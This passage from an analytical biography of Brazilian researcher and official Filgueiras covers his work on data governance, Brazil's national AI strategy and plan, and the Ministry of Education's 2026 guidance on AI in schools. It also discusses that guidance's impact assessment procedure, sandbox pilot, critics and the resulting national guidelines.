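Cantarini also complains that the authors do not explain how anyone would monitor or enforce democratic values. She argues that the claim that algorithms lack authorisation is too broad, because Brazilian and European data protection laws already provide legal grounds for processing personal data. This criticism seems weaker, because permission to process someone's data is not a democratic mandate to make decisions about them. But she is right that many researchers identified algorithmic bias without using institutional theory. So far the theory seems more useful for organising such findings than for producing new ones.

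### Who controls government data

Filgueiras's research on Brazil is more empirical. Much of it concerns data governance, the rules for who may use data, who must keep it accurate and secure, and who answers for mistakes. Governments need these rules before they can use AI on a large scale.

For *Designing data governance in Brazil* (2023), Filgueiras and Lizandro Lui interviewed federal policymakers. They conclude that data policy design was path dependent and tended to reinforce existing institutions, and that ambiguous rules led to conflict and made the policy ineffective. This resembles Filgueiras's 2018 account of Brazilian state reform, in which he blamed a lack of coordination. Interviews are a good way to learn how officials understand their conflicts with one another, but showing that the policy was ineffective would also require information about its results.

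Filgueiras and Lui then studied local government with Thayná Gomes Rosa and Gabriela Candido Ferreira. *The institutional design of data governance in Brazil* (2025) examined 27 municipalities with more than 500,000 inhabitants that had issued decrees to implement Brazil's general data protection law. The researchers used a method that grew out of work by Elinor Ostrom and Sue Crawford, who broke each rule down into its parts: who must, may or must not do something, under what conditions, and with what penalty. They also measured how restrictive the rules were and how wide a variety of people and things the rules covered.

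Filgueiras and colleagues found that the municipalities' arrangements varied widely and tended to be restrictive. They warn that this could obstruct innovation and create new risks for digital projects. The study shows what the decrees require but not how officials apply them, so the effect on innovation is still a prediction. Citizens may also need restrictive rules when a government holds their personal data. Filgueiras had called for strong privacy protection in his work on AI.

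### The 2021 AI strategy and its successor

Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation issued a national AI strategy in 2021. Filgueiras and Tainá Aguiar Junquilho criticised it in a 2023 article, calling it a "(non)perspective" in the title listed by dblp, a computer science bibliography.

Filgueiras and Junquilho examined how the government designed the strategy in the context of Brazil's long history of digital policies. The country already had separate programmes to encourage research and to bring AI into industry and government. Filgueiras and Junquilho argue that the strategy should have integrated these programmes but did not. They also criticise how the government involved other groups in drawing it up. Filgueiras had criticised earlier administrative reforms on similar grounds.

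CyberBRICS's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy* supports part of this criticism. The ministerial order that created the strategy required the ministry to create arrangements for setting priorities and monitoring progress, but did not set up a body to run the strategy. By contrast, Brazil's plans for digital transformation and for the internet of things (everyday objects that collect and share data online) had specific governing bodies from the start.

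A new plan has since replaced the strategy as the government's main AI policy. The government presented it in 2024, with planned investment of 23 billion reais over four years, and published an English version as MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan: AI for the Good of All* (2025). It is uncertain whether the ministry formally revoked the 2021 strategy. The money makes the new plan more substantial, but it does not by itself solve the problem that Filgueiras and Junquilho identified, because a well-funded plan can still consist of programmes that nobody coordinates.

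### Digital tools as a silent reform

Filgueiras brought his work on public administration and algorithms together in a 2025 essay, *Mudanças sociais, instrumentos digitais de ação pública e reengenharia sociotécnica do Estado*. He had used the phrase "silent reform" in the title of a 2023 book chapter. When the essay appeared, he was a director at the Ministry of Education, and so one of the public managers he was addressing.

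The essay begins with Latin Americans' growing distrust of their governments and falling support for democracy. Filgueiras argues that earlier reforms failed partly because reformers treated the state's instruments, such as regulations and budgets, as neutral techniques with predictable effects. New Public Management, for example, divided the state into agencies, so citizens had to go from one to another to get a service. Later reformers tried to restore coordination, but political setbacks undid much of their work.

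Filgueiras believes digital technology is now changing the state more deeply, in a process he calls "sociotechnical re-engineering" because it alters technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. When officials use AI to design or run a policy, they must also choose data and build models, and these choices affect who receives what. He considers the reform silent because it happens gradually and with little public attention.

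Filgueiras seems undecided about how worried to be about the new wave of reform. In the Portuguese essay, he describes it as driven by technique and having democratic potential. In *Cambios sociales y reingeniería sociotécnica del Estado* (2025), a Spanish version about Latin America as a whole, he writes that technique drives it at the expense of politics.

Filgueiras sets out several conditions for a democratic version of this reform. Governments need their own digital infrastructure and sound rules for data. He cites United Nations figures of 41 cloud providers in Latin America and 308 in Europe, and argues that dependence on foreign companies reduces Latin American countries to suppliers of raw data. Public managers need to learn how to design digital systems, and citizens should help design them from the beginning instead of complaining once they fail.

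He also wants people to keep control of the systems once they are in use. Officials would supervise the input data, assess the results and adjust the system. They could use audits and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying a new technology on a limited scale. This would work only if officials had the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the system. He discusses the skills they need but says little about time or authority.

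The essay has no case studies, and parts of it are open to the criticism he makes of earlier reformers. For example, he writes that blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single party controls, could reduce bureaucracy and remove intermediaries, which is also a prediction about the effects of a technical instrument.

The Brazilian federal government has also carried out part of its digital reform in public, publishing its digital strategies and promoting its online services. The word "silent" better describes the decisions inside the administration about which services to automate and what rules to build into them. Filgueiras's 2019 study of federal services is still his best evidence that such decisions have unequal results.

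## Writing AI guidance at the Ministry of Education, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, more than five years after leaving ENAP, Filgueiras returned to a management post in the federal government as the Ministry of Education's director of strategic information and innovation. In December 2025 he became its director of innovation, digital strategy and knowledge. The new title probably came with a reorganisation, because on 5 December 2025 the government replaced *Decreto nº 11.691, de 5 de setembro de 2023*, which had set out the ministry's structure.

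It is unclear whether he still holds the second post. His CV on gov.br, updated on 13 January 2026, and the credits of the ministry's main guidance on AI, published that February, both list it as current. Since then, Leonardo Barchini has replaced Camilo Santana as minister, which may have affected the ministry's directors.

Both posts are in the secretariat for information management, innovation and the evaluation of education policies (Segape), which led the work on that guidance. On 22 October 2025, Filgueiras represented the ministry at two meetings. In the morning he was one of eight speakers invited to a hearing on Brazil's AI plan, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). In the afternoon he was a guest at an online meeting of the National Education Council's commission on AI. The council brings together representatives of government and civil society and proposes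 national rules for education.

According to the minutes, Conselho Nacional de Educação's *Ata nº 32, de 22 de outubro de 2025* (2025), he told the commission that the ministry was holding a public consultation on its guidance until 29 October. He also described a proposal for a regulatory sandbox, where developers could test AI systems before schools adopted them widely. He wanted government, universities and companies to work on it together.

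### The Referencial

The ministry published the finished guidance, *Referencial para Desenvolvimento e Uso Responsáveis de Inteligência Artificial na Educação* (Dal Fabbro, Sanita and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. Segape had written a first version and discussed it at a workshop in Brasília on 18 and 19 August 2025. It opened a revised version to consultation from 10 October and received 57 more contributions. The ministry also asked for help from Andifes, the association of federal university heads, which set up a working group on AI.

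The credits list Filgueiras among 13 people responsible for research and writing, in alphabetical order by first name, but do not show who wrote which chapter. He may also have influenced the project as a manager, since he was a director in the secretariat responsible for it, but the text is collective and none of its ideas can safely be attributed to him alone.

The Referencial covers education from nursery to postgraduate study, and its recommendations are advisory. It calls meaningful human supervision essential and non-negotiable. It says teachers and managers should keep control of decisions that affect pupils and use AI only for support. To do this, they need to know roughly how a system works, what data it uses and where its recommendations stop being reliable.

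The writers give teachers the central role for educational reasons too. Pupils who can get a plausible answer at once may skip the effort that learning requires, and some systems tend to agree with a user's mistaken assumptions. The writers therefore want teachers to guide the use of AI and to rely less on written work and standard exercises when assessing pupils. They advise against AI in early childhood education, except where it helps to include children with disabilities. Older pupils should learn about AI before using it to learn other things, and in upper secondary school they can try AI tools in research projects.

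The writers expect AI to save teachers time on lesson plans, materials and administration, but they also expect teachers to check its output, take further training and help evaluate the systems, so the net time saved could be small. Filgueiras's 2025 essay on digital reform did not resolve this problem either.

### Data protection and the impact assessment

Chapter 10, on governance, begins with data protection. It argues that protecting pupils' data means more than preventing leaks, because a system that sorts pupils by performance or behaviour can stigmatise them or narrow their options. It calls for contracts that stop suppliers from using the data for advertising or to train other AI models, and advises schools to consult their communities before introducing a system.

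Brazil's data protection law requires specific consent from a parent or guardian when consent is the legal basis for using a child's data. The writers think individual consent is often inadequate for large AI systems because the processing is too complex for families to judge, so they point education departments to other legal grounds, such as carrying out a public policy. This is realistic, but it takes away a family's chance to refuse, so consultation with the school community deserves more than the brief mention they give it.

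The chapter's most detailed part is about algorithmic impact assessment, a documented procedure for finding and reducing the harm an AI system may do to people's rights. It is broader than the data protection report that Brazilian law already provides for, because it also covers bias and the effects on teaching. The chapter suggests that a committee of managers, teachers, data scientists, lawyers and parents carry out or review the assessment, with pupils taking part where appropriate.

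Suppose a city's education department is considering software that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out. The six steps would go roughly as follows:

1. The department defines the problem and asks whether a less intrusive method would solve it, such as having staff follow up absences. It then records what the software is for and what it must not do.
2. The committee examines the data and the model. If the supplier trained the software on large urban schools, it may miss the signs of trouble in rural or Indigenous ones. The supplier should provide technical documentation, although trade secrecy may limit how much.
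3. The committee lists the risks, including wrong predictions, security failures, loss of privacy and discrimination. A pupil's address, for example, may act as a stand-in for race or income. The committee rates each risk by its likelihood and its possible impact.
4. The department decides how to reduce each risk. It might restrict who sees the predictions and delete old data. A member of staff would decide how to help a pupil, and families would have a clear way to ask for a review of an automated decision.
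5. The committee checks the results separately for different groups and asks teachers whether they make sense. If the software identifies 81 of the 90 urban pupils who later leave but only 8 of the 20 rural ones, its overall success rate of 81% hides a rate of 40% in rural schools.
6. The department keeps monitoring the software after adopting it, collects complaints and suspends or withdraws it if it does harm.

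The writers say that significant discriminatory bias can be a reason to reject a system or stop using it, and that developers and suppliers must produce evidence that they have dealt with it. But the writers do not define how much bias is significant. In the example, the department would have to decide whether the gap between urban and rural pupils was acceptable.

The first two steps resemble the tests of objectives and data that Filgueiras proposed in 2021. But impact assessments are common in AI policy, so the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence.

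The procedure's main strength is that its first step is to decide whether the department needs the software at all. Its main weakness is the expertise it requires. A large state might be able to assemble the committee, but many of Brazil's municipalities are small and have no data scientists. Each school system may adapt the procedure to its capacity, which is sensible, but the places least able to check a supplier's claims may then also carry out the weakest assessments.

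### Technological autonomy and the sandbox

A school system's power over its suppliers also depends on whether it has alternatives. The Referencial cites an estimate that the Brazilian public sector paid foreign technology companies about 23 billion reais between 2014 and 2025, roughly what the country plans to invest through its entire AI plan. More than ten billion of that went on software licences, cloud computing and related services in the year to June 2025. Many public universities also use email and other services hosted by foreign companies.

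The writers warn that this dependence may give foreign governments access to pupils' data under laws such as the US Cloud Act, and that Brazilian officials cannot properly audit models whose code and workings they cannot see. They recommend that the state use its purchasing power to favour Brazilian systems with open licences. Filgueiras makes a similar case in his academic work. An open licence would help auditors more than being made in Brazil would, since a closed Brazilian system could be just as hard to inspect as a foreign one.

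Chapter 10 ends with sandboxes, and the ministry soon set one up. On 27 March 2026, Evânio de Araújo Júnior, the head of Segape, signed the call for a pilot, Ministério da Educação's *Edital nº 1/2026* (2026). The ministry offered six-month places for up to eight projects, with no funding. Universities, companies, civil society groups and public bodies could apply until 13 May. FURG, a federal university, held an internal call to choose a team to enter (*PROITI launches internal call for proposals to select an Artificial Intelligence project*, 2026).

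Participants must use anonymised data and first test their systems in a controlled environment. Using the systems in schools requires the ministry's formal permission, an ethical review and continuous human supervision. Participants may not use a system to replace teachers completely or let it make decisions without human review. Each must also write or revise an algorithmic impact assessment, which the Referencial only recommends.

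The Referencial describes a sandbox as a setting where a regulator partly and temporarily relaxes its rules. Under the call for the pilot, however, participants must still obey the law, and the special conditions are mostly closer contact with the ministry and freedom to adjust a system during testing. The pilot is therefore closer to supervised product testing than to an experiment with regulation, which is probably wise where children are involved.

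The ministry may learn less from the pilot about the AI that pupils already use. Only systems at an early stage of development can take part, and participants must publish their code under an open licence. General-purpose chatbots from large companies are unlikely to meet either condition. The ministry planned to announce the final list of projects on 23 June 2026, so a six-month pilot would run until about the end of the year.

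### The critics and the final text

During the consultation, three organisations sent the ministry a joint criticism of the draft: the National Campaign for the Right to Education, a UNESCO chair in open education at the University of Brasília, and the Alana Institute, which works on children's rights. Their *Contribuições para o documento "Referencial para Desenvolvimento e Uso Responsáveis"* (Pellanda, Amiel and colleagues, 2025) warned that the guidance could legitimise the spread of privatised AI in public education.

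Their broadest objection was that the draft treated AI as just another classroom tool. They wanted the ministry to treat it as a sociotechnical system, connected to companies, laws, working conditions and the environment. The objection is awkward because it is close to the academic view of Filgueiras, who helped write the text. The final version only partly addresses it. The concluding chapter calls AI a "sociotechnical resource", and chapter 10 covers foreign dependence and the capture of pupils' data. But an early definition still describes AI in education as a support tool, and chapter 10 does not discuss the environmental cost of computing.

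Pellanda and colleagues also complained that the draft did not specify who would govern the use of AI, at what level and with whose participation. The final text is clearer about legal roles. Education departments and schools generally control the data and answer for how it is used, while suppliers process it on their instructions. The proposed committees give teachers and families a place in decisions, but they are optional, and the final chapter calls for a national framework that others would have to create. The critics' complaint still largely applies to the division of power between the ministry, the states and the municipalities.

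Their third argument was that the draft made schools responsible for demanding transparency from companies that have far more money and expertise. They also noted that it did not mention the ECA Digital, a 2025 law protecting children online. The ministry corrected this, and chapter 10 now refers to the law several times. The rule that suppliers must prove they have dealt with bias also moves some of the burden to companies. Even so, education departments must still examine contracts, choose the legal grounds for using data and judge the suppliers' evidence. The Referencial itself has no penalty for a company that provides poor evidence, so much depends on whether a department is willing to refuse or end a contract.

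On some other points the final text comes closer to what the critics wanted. They had called the draft's references to sovereignty empty rhetoric, and the final version has proposals on public purchasing and national technology. They had also said the draft reduced racism to biased data. The final text discusses algorithmic racism directly, with the example of essay-marking systems that penalise forms of language more common among Black pupils, and recommends diverse teams as well as better data. The critics did not get the compulsory impact assessments they asked for. It is hard to say how much they influenced these changes, because the consultation received 57 contributions and the ministry had other advisers.

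### Basic education and the national guidelines

The ministry's secretariat for basic education published a companion document, *Inteligência Artificial na Educação Básica*, the same year. Menezes and Ariza (2026) wrote the content, and the credits list Filgueiras among nine people under "scientific and textual collaboration". Another of the nine is Rodrigo Nejm, apparently the same person who signed the joint criticism for the Alana Institute. The credits do not specify what either man contributed.

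Menezes and Ariza adopt the Referencial's distinction between teaching about AI, which belongs in the curriculum, and teaching with AI, which involves deciding whether and how to use it. They add seven guidelines and twelve learning goals for schools. They also state that AI in education cannot be reduced to digital tools, which is closer to the critics' position than the Referencial's own definition is. They cite a 2024 survey, conducted well before the ministry issued its advice, in which 37% of pupils who used the internet, and 70% of those in upper secondary school, said they used generative AI for school research and activities.

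National guidelines followed on 10 November 2026, when the ministry approved an opinion of the National Education Council. According to Agência Gov's *Governo do Brasil estabelece diretrizes para uso responsável da IA na educação* (2026), a commission from the council's two chambers prepared them with the help of technical meetings, a public hearing and outside specialists. Celso Niskier and Israel Batista were among the rapporteurs. The private schools' confederation, Confenen (2026), had already described the new rules in a note of 2 September.

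The guidelines apply to public and private institutions at every level and give them a year to adapt. Like the Referencial, they keep responsibility and authority with education professionals. They also require teacher-training degrees to cover digital literacy. O Tempo's *MEC proíbe uso de inteligência artificial sem supervisão por alunos* (2026) reports that children up to the fifth year of school may not use AI without supervision.

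Filgueiras spoke to the council's commission as a guest in October 2025, while it was preparing its opinion. The minutes do not list him as a member or mention him taking part in the drafting. His remarks and the Referencial may have influenced the council, but the shared principle of human supervision is too common in AI policy to be evidence of that influence.
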